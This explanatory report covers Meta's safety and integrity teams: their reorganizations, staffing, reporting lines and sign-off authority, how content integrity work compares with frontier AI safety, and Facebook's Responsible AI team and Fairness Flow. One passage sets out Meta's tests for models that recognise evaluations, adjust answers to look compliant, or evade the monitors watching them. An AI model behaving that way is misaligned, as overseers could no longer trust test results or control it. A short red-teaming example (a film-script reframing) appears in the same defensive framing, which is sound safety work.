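# Safety work at Meta: who does it, where they sit and what they can stop

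## Meta's safety teams and the questions to ask about them

Meta Platforms is the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It also builds its own AI models, offers them in those apps through an assistant called Meta AI, and has let anyone download some of them. Several groups of employees have had the job of keeping these products from doing harm. The groups have different histories and bosses, and since 2018 the company has moved, merged or dissolved most of them at least once. A team's name doesn't show whether the team can change what Meta releases.

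### Some basic terms

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Meta needs a more precise definition because its rules on catastrophic risk apply only to frontier models. Under its April 2026 policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model can qualify through its abilities or through the amount of computation used to train it. It qualifies on ability if it is reasonably likely to outperform Meta's existing models, or the most advanced models anywhere, in chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, or escape from human control. It also qualifies if it probably equals a model Meta has already judged dangerous. It qualifies on computation if Meta used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it.

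The first version of the policy, from 2025, covered forthcoming Meta models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. A model slightly behind its rivals fell outside that definition, even if it was the most capable Meta had ever built. The newer wording can cover such a model.

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. In a closed release, Meta keeps the weights and puts the model into its products, so it can later add a filter or switch the model off. If it publishes the weights in an open release, it can do neither to copies people have already downloaded, and those people can train the safeguards away. A safety team with doubts about an open model therefore has to act on them before release.

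Red teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find out how it fails before someone else does. A tester might ask for help with a burglary, get a refusal, and then ask for the same thing as a scene in a film script. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes thousands of test scenarios aimed at finding weaknesses, and a count of how often the attempts succeed. A low count is evidence only about the attacks the testers thought of. Meta acknowledges that "no evaluation is exhaustive", so it also monitors live traffic.

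### Who has done the work

Integrity is Meta's word for finding and limiting harmful content, accounts and conduct on its platforms. Other companies call it trust and safety. One integrity unit, Civic Integrity, handled elections and politicians' posts. Citing internal memos, Heath (2020) reported in *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions* that Facebook, which became Meta a year later, was dispersing the unit's roughly 300 people into a larger organization, Central Integrity. Integrity staff also includes the people who moderate posts. By November 2026 employees were saying that layoffs had cut moderation teams by half or two-thirds, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), which retells a Guardian article.

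Privacy and product risk staff check new features before launch. Meta requires a risk review for launches across the company, whether of a new Instagram button or a chatbot. In October 2025 Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer, announced cuts to this staff. Meta let more than 100 of them go, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, notes that Meta's AI division lost 600 jobs in the same week.

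Meta's Responsible AI team grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In March 2018 the public learned that the political consultancy had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Hao (2021) reports in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* that the chief technology officer then asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had done as much as anyone to spread machine learning through the company, to start a team that would examine how Facebook's algorithms affected society. The team named itself the Society and AI Lab, and in 2020 it merged with a data privacy group to form Responsible AI.

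Facebook set up FAIR, short for Fundamental AI Research, to advance what AI can do. In December 2013 it recruited Yann LeCun, one of the best-known scientists in the field, to lead the lab. FAIR isn't a safety team, but Meta has sometimes put safety specialists there, or planned to.

Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) has housed the company's AI model, product and research teams, including FAIR, since June 2025. Alexandr Wang runs it as Chief AI Officer. Under him, a Director of Alignment and Risk assesses the risks of frontier models (alignment is the work of making a model pursue what its developers intend). In June 2026, MSL brought in the founders and staff of Virtue AI, a startup that sold automated red teaming and other security tools, but they had left by October. In *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, Gold (2026) reports that Meta spokesperson Andy Stone attributed the split to clashing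 work styles and said that MSL remained focused on safety.

### The reorganizations

Meta has alternated between centralizing its AI staff and spreading them across the company. In 2022 it broke up a central AI division because, in the view of Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, the structure made it hard to turn research into products. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the Responsible AI team moved to a department that makes tools for nonprofits. Early the next year Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, created a generative AI group that reported directly to the chief product officer, according to *Where Is Meta's Generative Play?*, from the same publisher. Meta later disbanded the Responsible AI team and moved most of its staff to the generative AI group, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team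 to focus more on generative AI* (2023).

After that, Meta switched more often between splitting up its AI teams and centralizing them. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) describes a split into smaller teams that was meant to speed up product work. About a month later, Zuckerberg put everything under MSL in a memo that Goldman obtained (*Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org*, 2025). By the following spring, Meta had a new AI engineering organization outside MSL, under Bosworth (The Decoder, *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division*).

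| Date | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Facebook starts the Society and AI Lab | Hao |
| 2020 | The lab and a data privacy team form Responsible AI | Hao |
| December 2020 | Civic Integrity's staff disperse into Central Integrity | Heath |
| 2022 | Responsible AI moves to Social Impact, FAIR to the virtual-reality division | *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* |
| February 2023 | Generative AI group starts under the chief product officer | *Where Is Meta's Generative Play?* |
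| November 2023 | Meta breaks up Responsible AI | Verdict |
| May 2025 | AI organization splits into smaller teams; FAIR stays separate | Axios |
| June 2025 | MSL takes in the model, product and FAIR teams | Goldman |
| October 2025 | More than 100 risk staff and 600 MSL staff lose their jobs | The Week; Shibu |
| March 2026 | Applied AI engineering organization starts alongside MSL | The Decoder |
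| April 2026 | Meta names the two MSL posts that decide on frontier risk | Meta |
| June 2026 | Virtue AI's people join MSL | Gold |
| October 2026 | Meta lets them go | Gold |

Some plans are dropped before they would appear in a table like this one. Shanklin (2026), in *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*, reported that Meta had dropped a reorganization in which it would have laid off thousands of people.

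### Mandate, staffing, placement, authority

Each of these changes raises the question of whether safety work at Meta got stronger or weaker. That question is too broad to answer as a whole, so it helps to split it into four parts.

A team's mandate is the set of problems it has been told to work on and those it has been told to leave alone. It can be narrower than the team's name suggests. When Hao asked what Responsible AI was doing about lies and hate speech on Facebook, the company's people would only discuss bias, such as an algorithm that shows certain job advertisements to white users and not to minorities.

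Staffing covers how many people do the work, what they know and how long they stay. Figures are rare and quickly become outdated. For instance, TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* notes that Responsible AI had already lost members to layoffs in the months before its breakup.

Placement is the part of the company a team belongs to and the executive it reports to. That executive hears about problems first and has a large say in the team's budget. People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team* describes the planned reporting lines for Virtue AI's three founders. Two were to report to Nat Friedman, who leads MSL's work on products and applied research, and the third to the head of FAIR. Friedman would have overseen both a safety team and the release of a product.

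Authority is the power to change or stop a release. Its clearest form is sign-off, where a named person or body must approve a product before it goes out. Authority can shift without any change to the organization chart. A report by the American broadcaster NPR, carried by the radio station WYSU (2025), describes such a shift in Meta's product risk review. Updates used to need approval from risk assessors before they could reach billions of users. Under the new system, the engineers who build a product can judge its risks themselves, with human review in some cases.

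A safety team's size, reporting line, mandate and power to stop a launch don't always go together. Suppose a company wants to launch a voice assistant on June 1. Team A has 200 people and reports to the head of product. Its mandate covers anything that could hurt a user, but it can only advise. In May it finds that the assistant gets medicine doses wrong in 3 out of 100 conversations, and it sends the head of product a memo recommending a delay. The head of product reads the memo, asks for a fix by autumn and launches on June 1.

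Suppose Team B reviews the same launch instead. It has six people and reports to the company's chief lawyer, and no product may go out without its signature. It checks only whether the assistant gives away personal data, and finds that the assistant does so in 1 conversation out of 1,000. Team B refuses to sign, and the launch slips by three weeks.

B is smaller than A, but it held up the launch over a fault thirty times rarer than the one A couldn't stop. Still, B would have approved the assistant with the dosing problem without objection, because doses lie outside its mandate. A may do more good than the story suggests, because two hundred people who work beside the engineers can get many small faults fixed in March that never make it into a memo. An outsider would also want to know who can overrule B and whether B has ever refused to approve a product. If it never has, every product may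 have been fine, or the team may have learned not to say no.

### What counts as evidence

Meta's own policies and reports are the best evidence of its formal rules. They show who formally has sign-off authority, and the change log appended to Meta's framework shows when a rule got tighter or looser. But these documents can't show whether anyone follows the rules. For example, Meta promises that the Chief AI Officer will give the Director of Alignment and Risk enough people, money and computing power for state-of-the-art work, but that promise doesn't show how many people the director actually has.

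Court and regulator documents are better evidence of what happened, because a witness who lies under oath risks punishment and a court can force a company to hand over documents. But a filing may contain only one side's claims. Frances Haugen, a former product manager who leaked a large number of internal Facebook documents in 2021, filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, the US securities regulator, according to Michigan Public (2021). The complaints prove that she made the allegations, but only a finding by the SEC or a court would show that an authority had accepted them.

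Leaked memos rank next. Managers write them for their own staff at the time of the decision, so a genuine memo is strong evidence of what the company ordered. It is weaker evidence of the reasons, because managers also use memos to persuade staff to accept the decision. Protti told employees that automation had brought "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes" but didn't say how many jobs would go; the press reported that figure. Leakers also choose what to leak. Zuckerberg made this objection to Haugen's documents in a statement that CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed* summarizes as a charge of cherry-picking. He had an interest in saying so, but outsiders can't easily test the charge because they don't have the rest of the files.

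Press reports based on unnamed sources can cover things that no document records, such as whether employees felt free to object. Many of Hao's sources asked for anonymity because they had signed nondisclosure agreements or feared retaliation. Those are good reasons, but anonymity prevents readers from judging how much a source was in a position to know. Retelling then adds mistakes. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), a second retelling of the same Guardian article, describes the moderation teams that had shrunk *by* half or two-thirds as teams *with* two-thirds or half of their former staff. For the worst-hit teams, this changes the share of staff remaining from a third to half.

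The end of Civic Integrity shows why it helps to compare several kinds of evidence. Haugen told a Senate subcommittee, in testimony quoted by Time, that Facebook had dissolved the team. The company denied to Vice that it had disbanded it. The memos that Heath saw explain both statements, because the staff were to keep working on integrity in other teams while the unit with its own head ceased to exist. The dispute over the word "disbanded" is therefore mostly about which of the four things matters. The team's placement certainly changed, but its staffing hardly did, at least on the day. The memos alone can't show whether the staff kept their old mandate or had the same authority in their new teams.

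Job advertisements are the weakest of these kinds of evidence. An advertisement shows that Meta wanted to fill a post at the time, and it often gives the duties and the team. It doesn't show that anybody took the job or that the post carried any power. Even completed hires can mislead. For example, a count of MSL's safety staff in July 2026 would have been misleading because it would have included the people from Virtue AI.

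## Content integrity work compared with frontier AI safety

For years Meta has told the public that about 40,000 people work on safety and security there. That number mostly covers integrity work, which deals with what people do on Meta's platforms. Frontier safety deals with what a model could do by itself or help somebody else do. The two partly overlap, but someone who is good at one may not be able to contribute much to the other.

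### Users' conduct and models' abilities

Integrity reviewers and frontier testers both work on online fraud. If an Instagram account writes to 400 pensioners about a bitcoin investment that doesn't exist, an integrity reviewer decides whether the account breaks Meta's rules, and Meta removes it if it does. A frontier tester examines a model that the public may never have used, to find out whether it could run the whole fraud, from choosing victims to laundering the money, far more cheaply than a criminal gang can today. Meta lists large-scale fraud of this kind among the catastrophic outcomes in its Advanced AI Scaling Framework. One ability Meta looks for is managing tens of thousands of believable accounts with hardly any human help.

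Integrity work begins with written policies that define, for example, what counts as bullying. Engineers then train classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. Some posts are removed automatically and others go to a human reviewer. Because there are so many posts, staff can judge their work by averages, such as the share of removals that turn out to be mistakes.

Frontier testers have no past catastrophes to count, so they test whether a model has the abilities needed to cause one. For cyberattacks, Meta starts with simple capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a system to find hidden text. The score is the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds. If the score reaches 75% in any category of challenge, Meta moves on to harder tests and holds back the planned release until they are complete.

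A model can reach that score even if most of its attempts fail. If each attempt has a 13% chance of working, all ten fail about 25% of the time (0.87^10), so at least one succeeds about 75% of the time. A classifier that caught 13% of bullying posts would be poor, but the same rate can be enough for an attacker, who needs to get in only once. When a model does well on the early tests, Meta may bring in expert red teamers or run an uplift study, which compares how far people get on a task with and without the model.

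Deception is a harder problem for frontier testers than for integrity staff. Integrity staff are used to spammers who change their wording to get past filters, but a model might behave better specifically because it recognizes a test. Meta's framework covers the ability to recognize tests, called evaluation awareness, and the ability to adjust answers during tests to appear to follow the rules. Good test results from a model with both abilities would be weak evidence of how it behaves after release. Meta also considers whether a model could disable or evade the systems that monitor it in use.

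The harms also develop at different speeds. A false claim about polling hours can reach a million people in a morning, but integrity staff can watch it spread and step in. A small group learning to make a chemical weapon might spend months on it without Meta noticing, then do all the damage in a day. Loss of control could begin before a release, since Meta considers it about as likely when only its employees use a model as after release.

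Meta can undo many integrity mistakes. If it wrongly closes an account, the user can appeal. People will still have a large role in those appeals as AI takes over more moderation, according to EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*. The Oversight Board, an outside body, also reviews some of Meta's content decisions and recommends changes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. It had committed to implementing 80% of them or exploring whether it could, so the 80% may include changes it never makes.

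Some content integrity failures are as irreversible as frontier AI safety failures. Meta can't take back instructions for making a nerve agent once a model has given them to someone. Similarly, a post left up too long in a politically fragile country can contribute to violence that deleting the post later won't undo. The Information reported that Civic Integrity, the former elections unit, also worked on Facebook's influence in such countries, including Myanmar.

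### What the 40,000 includes

The company's safety and security staff grew from 10,000 to 40,000 in the five years to September 2021, according to The Star's *Facebook spent over $13 billion on safety, security since 2016* (2021). Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) announced that the teams would double to 20,000 that year, including 7,500 content reviewers. Some reviewers were Facebook employees, and others were contractors or worked for partner companies.

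The 40,000 also included outside contractors who moderated content, according to a spokesman cited in *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts* (Wagner, 2021). Meta (2022) reported that partner companies employed more than 15,000 reviewers in January 2022. If Meta counted the two figures in the same way, these reviewers made up over a third of the total. Their work was necessary, but it's hard to see how a reviewer at an outside firm could have delayed a product launch.

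The 40,000 total is a poor measure of frontier safety work. Facebook reached it in 2021, more than three years before Meta published its first policy on catastrophic risk from AI models. Facebook's *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021) lists an earlier total of 35,000 among the company's election preparations, and a later Meta page puts "over 40,000" next to a line about disabling billions of fake accounts. Even a large change in frontier staffing would barely affect the total. If Meta had 25 frontier specialists and hired 75 more, the team would be four times as large, but the total would rise by less than 0.2%.

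Integrity work can also change in ways the total doesn't show. The total rose from over 35,000 in October 2019 to 40,000 in September 2021. In December 2020, Facebook dispersed Civic Integrity's roughly 300 people to teams under Guy Rosen, a vice president. The Information reported that the unit's head, Samidh Chakrabarti, was expected to look for a new role after a leave.

Five former employees told Time that the unit's members had taken an informal oath to "serve the people's interest first, not Facebook's." The unit's 300 people were less than 1% of the 40,000, but with their own head and a norm like that, they may have been better able to resist pressure than if they had been spread over many teams. *Facebook Election Backsliding*, a list by the advocacy group Accountable Tech, notes that supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol five weeks after the breakup, and that some of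 them had organized on Facebook. The timing doesn't show that an intact unit would have prevented the attack.

### Integrity staffing since 2022

Facebook's core election team in 2020 had more than 300 members from across the company. By the 2022 midterms it had dispersed, and about 60 people still worked mainly on elections, according to Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO*. Some of the 300 may also have belonged to Civic Integrity, so adding the two losses could count some people twice.

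In September 2022 Meta broke up a much smaller group, Responsible Innovation, which had about two dozen engineers, ethics experts and others. Since 2018 they had helped product teams look for possible harms early. Most were to move to other roles at Meta, but Fortune (2022) reported that the company didn't guarantee everyone a job.

Meta then cut around 21,000 jobs across the company in 2022 and 2023, according to NewsX's *‘Your Role…’: What Meta’s Heartbreaking 4 AM Layoff Email To Employees Said* (2026), which doesn't give a separate figure for integrity. Meta's public figure for people working on safety and security hardly changed. In October 2024 its head of public policy for Canada told parliamentarians that the figure was 40,000, according to openparliament.ca (2024). The cuts may have spared those teams, contractors may have filled the gaps, or Meta may not have updated the figure.

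The same official said that Meta had invested more than $50 billion in this work since 2016. Meta's *Preventing election interference*, an undated page, puts the figure at more than $20 billion, also since 2016. The page may be old, or the two totals may cover different things, but a gap that large is a reason not to rely on either.

Meta changed the goals of its integrity work in January 2025, when it ended its fact-checking program, in which outside organizations had rated posts, and revised its moderation policies. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that mistaken takedowns then fell by half and that total removals, including those of hateful content and bullying, fell by as much as 50%. Meta reported that the amount of rule-breaking content had stayed about the same in most areas, but that measure may leave out some posts that would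 have broken the old rules.

Cuts to outside moderation continued that spring. Meta ended a contract with Telus, a Canadian company that moderated content for it in Barcelona. The Spanish union CCOO counted 2,059 affected workers, according to a Vietnamese report, Báo Gia Lai's *Meta cắt giảm hơn 2.000 nhân viên kiểm duyệt nội dung*. Meta denied that its capacity to moderate would shrink.

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely less on outside vendors as it gave more moderation to AI, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026). Three months later the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review, and that Meta wanted that share to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.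 heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) gives the same figures.

The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, presents the 90% as a share of staff, but the other two reports describe it as a share of review tasks. The tasks left to people could well be the slow ones, so the number of jobs might fall by less than 90%.

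Meta says that in tests since March its language models have made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. An insider told the Financial Times that the models still remove harmless posts and that there isn't enough oversight for such a fast rollout. Both could be right, since a model can do better than people on average and still make mistakes that no person would.

None of these reports gives a new total to compare with the 40,000. Engadget's *Meta has reportedly laid off 8,000 employees* covers the company-wide layoffs of May 2026, which cut about a tenth of Meta's workforce, but gives no separate figure for integrity staff.

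### What carries over to frontier models

Integrity staff have spent years working out where criticism ends and harassment begins, and a chatbot has to make the same kind of distinction. In April 2026 Meta described how it had used that experience for its new model, Muse Spark. Earlier models had learned to handle situations one at a time, for instance by refusing a request or sending the user to a trusted source. Meta found that hard to scale, so it turned its trust and safety guidelines into testable principles and trained Muse Spark on the rules and the reasons behind them.

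Suppose a rule forbids helping a user track an ex-partner's phone. A model that has learned only the rule might still help the user find out where the ex-partner parks. If it has also learned that secret tracking makes stalking easier, it is more likely to refuse both requests. Meta expects teaching the reason along with the rule to work better in situations nobody foresaw. That is plausible, but the post doesn't compare the two training methods.

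People still write the principles, check them against real situations and add safeguards for what the model misses. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a similar division of labor in moderation, where experts write the policies and train and evaluate the AI systems.

Frontier models are also becoming tools for integrity work. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation, but The Decoder reports that the company recently told staff to switch to Muse Spark. The moderation models learn from past decisions by human reviewers. As Meta employs fewer reviewers, it will have fewer new human decisions to train the models on or check them against.

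Other parts of frontier safety need people with different training. An experienced reviewer can see that a user is asking for help with a biological weapon, but it takes a biologist to judge whether the model's answer would work. Meta's principles affect which requests a model fulfills but don't remove its dangerous knowledge, so Meta usually assesses a model's abilities before adding safeguards and may train a version that doesn't refuse anything.

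### Where Meta draws the line

Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework covers only harms that are plausible, catastrophic, "net new" (impossible today without general-purpose AI) and either instantaneous or irremediable. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms won't meet all four criteria, for instance because they unfold gradually. It calls these harms serious and leaves them to "other safety and integrity processes."

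There is a good argument for a narrow list. If a test result can stop a release, testers need to know exactly what they are looking for, and Meta says it chose the criteria to make the framework workable. It also makes little sense to hold back a model over something anyone can already do with a search engine.

But the criteria tend to exclude the harms Meta has the most experience with. Bullying, political lies and compulsive scrolling existed before general-purpose AI, and they usually do their damage slowly. The criteria include fraud only when AI makes it much cheaper or faster to commit.

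Another process is the product risk review, in which reviewers used to ask whether a new feature could harm minors or spread toxic content. WYSU reported that Meta has been automating their work.

### The chatbot standards of 2025

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards." The document, more than 200 pages long, set out which chatbot behavior Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. It allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them, according to the Taipei Times version of the story (2025).

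This case has features of both kinds of work. Meta's own model produced the words, as in frontier safety, but integrity staff have dealt with this danger to children for years. The four criteria in Meta's framework show where such a case would go. They have not changed since the first version in February 2025, so they were already in place when Reuters published its story.

| Criterion | What Meta requires | Romantic chats with children |
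|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path to the harm that testers can simulate | Met: a tester can pose as a child |
| Catastrophic | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects | Debatable: the harm to a child can be grave, but it's unclear how many children it would have to reach |
| Net new | Impossible today at that scale or cost, or for that actor, without general-purpose AI | Debatable: adults groom children without AI, but one adult can't talk to thousands at once |
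| Instantaneous or irremediable | Immediate impact, or no feasible remedy | Probably not met: the harm builds up over many conversations, and Meta can change the chatbot |

A harm that fails any one criterion is excluded, so this one would probably go to the other processes. Meta later tested Muse Spark against its long-standing policies, including those on child safety, before releasing it. It has also promised to publish a model spec, which describes how each frontier model should behave, and the results of tests against it.

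A bad result on child safety wouldn't count toward the risk thresholds in Meta's framework. If a model could substantially help someone make a chemical weapon, Meta would have to reduce the risk before releasing the model. For harms outside the framework, Meta says only that it may take other factors into account.

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved the chatbot standards, according to the document as reported by Global News. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone later called this kind of content "inconsistent with our policies," according to The Decoder. If he was right, they had approved standards that contradicted the company's own rules.

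The press accounts don't explain how that happened. An approver may have read only the pages that concerned their own department. Lawyers may have looked for legal exposure and engineers for rules that trainers could apply, with each group assuming somebody else had thought about children. Or someone may have objected and lost the argument. The accounts don't name a child safety or integrity team among the approvers, although such specialists may have worked in public policy.

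Approving a rulebook also has wider effects than approving a single launch, because a mistake in it can affect every chatbot that staff and contractors train using it. Because several departments shared the approval, it's hard for an outsider to tell who should have caught this mistake.

Meta described the passage as an error. In a letter to the company, Senator Ed Markey called the error inexplicable, given that staff had reportedly reviewed and approved the document. According to the letter, Meta had used the guidelines internally and didn't revise them until the Reuters report made them public. Reuters puts the change slightly earlier, after its reporters had sent Meta their questions. In both accounts, Meta made the correction only after people outside the company had found the problem.

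## What Facebook's Responsible AI team could and could not work on before 2023

In April 2018 five people from different parts of Facebook formed the Society and AI Lab, which later became Responsible AI. Its leader, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had previously run Applied Machine Learning, the group that put the company's AI research into its products. His engineers had built models to select the ads people saw, and the news feed staff then adopted the same techniques. Hao, whose 2021 investigation is the main public source on the team, reports that Quiñonero Candela was free to work on any problem he chose concerning AI's effects on society.

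Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, had asked for the Responsible AI team. Before the 2022 reorganization, it belonged to the company's central AI division under Jerome Pesenti, the vice president of AI. The division also included the teams that developed AI for recommendations and advertising, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*. Responsible AI therefore shared a boss with engineers whose work it might criticize.

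One early proposal addressed polarization directly by using a model to find comments that expressed extreme views. Facebook would hide these comments by default but let readers open them. The team's members expected to start by writing guidelines for product teams and hoped eventually to evaluate the company's AI projects and stop any that broke the guidelines. But former employees told Hao that it was hard to get money or support for work that didn't help Facebook grow, and many of the team's ideas stayed theoretical.

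### How bias became the priority

Hao argues that Facebook's leaders steered the team toward work on bias and away from misinformation and polarization, because work on those two problems threatened engagement. Engagement is Facebook's term for how much people use the platform, including their likes, comments and shares. The evidence is better for some parts of Hao's argument than for others.

Krishna Gade, who managed news feed engineering at Facebook from 2016 to 2018, told the journalist Karen Hao that engineers tested each new model on a small share of users and discarded it if engagement fell too far. Outrageous posts attract comments and shares, so this process favored models that promoted them. In a 2016 internal presentation, a Facebook researcher said that the company's recommendation tools caused 64% of all joins to extremist groups. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg published a chart in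 which posts got more engagement the closer they came to breaking Facebook's rules.

Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, objected on Twitter to this part of the story. The Next Web (2021) quotes him as writing that polarization in the United States began rising before Facebook existed, and that it had fallen in many countries where people used Facebook just as much. He blamed cable news and talk radio. That is a reasonable argument against treating Facebook as the main cause of a country's polarization, but it doesn't rebut the 64% figure, which concerns what Facebook recommended to its own users.

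Hao also describes leaders who turned down fixes. In 2017 Chris Cox, the chief product officer, set up a task force that found a link between maximizing engagement and polarization. It suggested changes such as recommending a wider range of groups, and acknowledged that some of its ideas were "antigrowth." Most of the changes were never adopted, and the task force disbanded. A former researcher told Hao about a similar proposal to show less depressing material to users who seemed depressed. A Facebook spokesperson said she could find no documentation of that proposal, and the company has publicly disputed the Wall Street Journal's reporting on the task force. These proposals came from other teams, so they are evidence of what Quiñonero Candela could expect if he proposed something similar, but they don't show that anyone told him not to.

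The best evidence that Facebook's leadership steered the team's work is a meeting on September 20, 2018, three weeks after Donald Trump used the hashtag #StopTheBias to accuse technology companies of suppressing conservatives. Zuckerberg met Quiñonero Candela for the first time since the team's founding and asked him what he had learned about bias and how to remove it from the models that moderate content. Bias became the team's top priority, and the team got more money and people. Rachad Alao, who joined as its engineering director the next spring, told Hao on the record that the leadership had been "very, very pushy" about expanding this work.

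Facebook denies that it worked on bias to protect its growth or to get ahead of new laws. A spokesperson told Hao that the company founded the team because it "was the right thing to do." That would explain why Facebook founded the team in the spring, but not why the priorities changed in September. Hao also reports that Schroepfer expected Congress to pass laws against algorithmic discrimination soon, and presents this as a further reason for Facebook to make progress. If she is right, regulation was at least part of the motive.

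The team was interested in bias before the meeting. Isabel Kloumann, one of the five founders, had brought Fairness Flow, an early tool for measuring it. She presented the tool at Facebook's developer conference in May 2018, almost four months before Trump's hashtag. Quartz reported that Facebook had first tried it on the algorithm that matches job seekers with employers, and that the company didn't say whether it had found any bias. Facebook had good reasons to do this work whatever Trump said. It was running thousands of models and had measured almost none of them for bias, and a few months later the US housing department accused it of discrimination in housing advertisements. Zuckerberg seems to have made one of the team's existing interests its main job.

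A spokesperson told Hao that Facebook spread the work on ranking and misinformation across other teams that knew their own part of the platform. Quiñonero Candela also said that it was other teams' job, and that his own couldn't study everything. Hao went through the company's full list of integrity projects and found no team with a mandate to change the recommendation systems to limit misinformation. Schroepfer had told her earlier that Facebook creates a dedicated team for any area that is important and poorly defined, and this work seems to fit that description.

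Facebook put a lot of effort into catching bad posts. According to *Social Engagement vs. Social Good*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the dispute, the company said that AI had flagged about 95% of the hate speech the company removed in one period of 2020. That figure covers only the hate speech Facebook removed, so it doesn't measure how much Facebook missed. Removing posts also doesn't change what kinds of posts the ranking models promote. Zuckerberg had promised in 2018 to push posts that nearly broke the rules lower in the feed, but Facebook still had to recognize such posts before it could demote them.

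LeCun called Hao's article "full of factual errors and incorrect assumptions of ill intent." MIT Technology Review made one correction, about whether a policy executive had used Fairness Flow, and clarified when Alao had joined. Neither change affects the account of how the team's work narrowed. Retellings have been less accurate. *Social Engagement vs. Social Good* says that the team built models that reduced misinformation and that managers then discouraged these models. Hao reports early ideas from the team and studies by other researchers, but no such models.

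Facebook was also preparing its employees for the wider argument about polarization. Daring Fireball's *Facebook’s Playbook for Responding to Polarization Accusations* (2021) points to a BuzzFeed News report on an internal presentation that followed Hao's article. One anonymous former employee who had studied polarization at the company called the presentation "corporate gaslighting disguised as a research brief."

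### What Fairness Flow measures

Fairness Flow lets an engineer compare how a model performs for different groups of people. The engineer supplies the model's predictions, the correct answers and the group each person belongs to, such as an age bracket, and gets separate results for each group.

Deciding which differences are unfair is harder. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), whose sixteen authors included Quiñonero Candela and Kloumann, explains the method with imaginary cancer patients. The same numbers work for a filter that removes bullying posts. Suppose Facebook decides that leaving up one bullying post is as bad as wrongly removing four harmless ones. If a post has a probability *p* of being bullying, the expected harm is 1 − *p* from removing it and 4*p* from keeping it. Removal is better when 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 20%.

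The filter now applies this rule to posts from two groups of users:

| Chance that a post is bullying | Group A | Group B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 posts, 1 bullying | 10 posts, 1 bullying | Keep |
| About 17% | 6 posts, 1 bullying | 12 posts, 2 bullying | Keep |
| 25% | 8 posts, 2 bullying | 4 posts, 1 bullying | Remove |
| 50% | 10 posts, 5 bullying | 6 posts, 3 bullying | Remove |

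The filter misses 2 of the 9 bullying posts from group A (22%) and 3 of the 7 from group B (43%). It wrongly removes 11 of A's 25 harmless posts (44%) and 6 of B's 25 (24%). On these figures, it looks far too lenient toward B.

An engineer could make the miss rates nearly equal by leaving up A's posts in the 25% row. The filter would then miss 4 of A's 9 bullying posts, or 44%. But this would leave up two more bullying posts to save six harmless ones, and Facebook has decided that two bullying posts are as bad as eight wrongful removals, so the total harm would be greater. The miss rates originally differed because the two groups have different mixtures of clear and doubtful cases.

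For this reason Bakalar and colleagues compare the posts at the removal line. If 20% of A's posts at the line are bullying but only 10% of B's are, the filter is removing B's posts on weaker evidence. It treats a missed bullying post from B as nine times as bad as a wrongful removal (0.9 divided by 0.1), compared with four times for A. The filter needs fixing unless somebody chose that difference on purpose.

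The comparison depends on accurate and complete data. Fairness Flow can check ordinary reviewers' decisions against those of experts, but experts can be biased too. Facebook also rarely collected or estimated users' race, religion or sexual orientation, and Bakalar and colleagues acknowledge that they sometimes couldn't analyze a group for lack of data. Mike Cook, an AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, objected to Facebook's standard itself in comments to VentureBeat. He thought a model that showed advertisements for technology jobs mostly to men would meet the standard if mostly men clicked on them, because the model would agree with the data.

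The paper partly answers Cook. It separates mistakes in applying a rule from faults in the rule and faults in the product's goals. Engineers can fix the mistakes, policy staff can change the rule, and only the product's leaders can change its goals. This division also shows why Fairness Flow was poorly suited to the problems Hao had asked about. A ranking model could be fair, in that it predicts equally well for every group which angry posts people will share, and still spread anger. The fault would lie in the goal, and Responsible AI didn't set the news feed's goals.

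### A rival definition of fairness

The filter in the example removes 53% of A's posts and 31% of B's. Under the team's guidelines, this difference isn't unfair in itself, because A's posts include more bullying. The Fairness Flow documentation applied the same reasoning to politics. If conservatives post a larger share of misinformation, a good model will flag more conservative posts, and the same holds for liberals.

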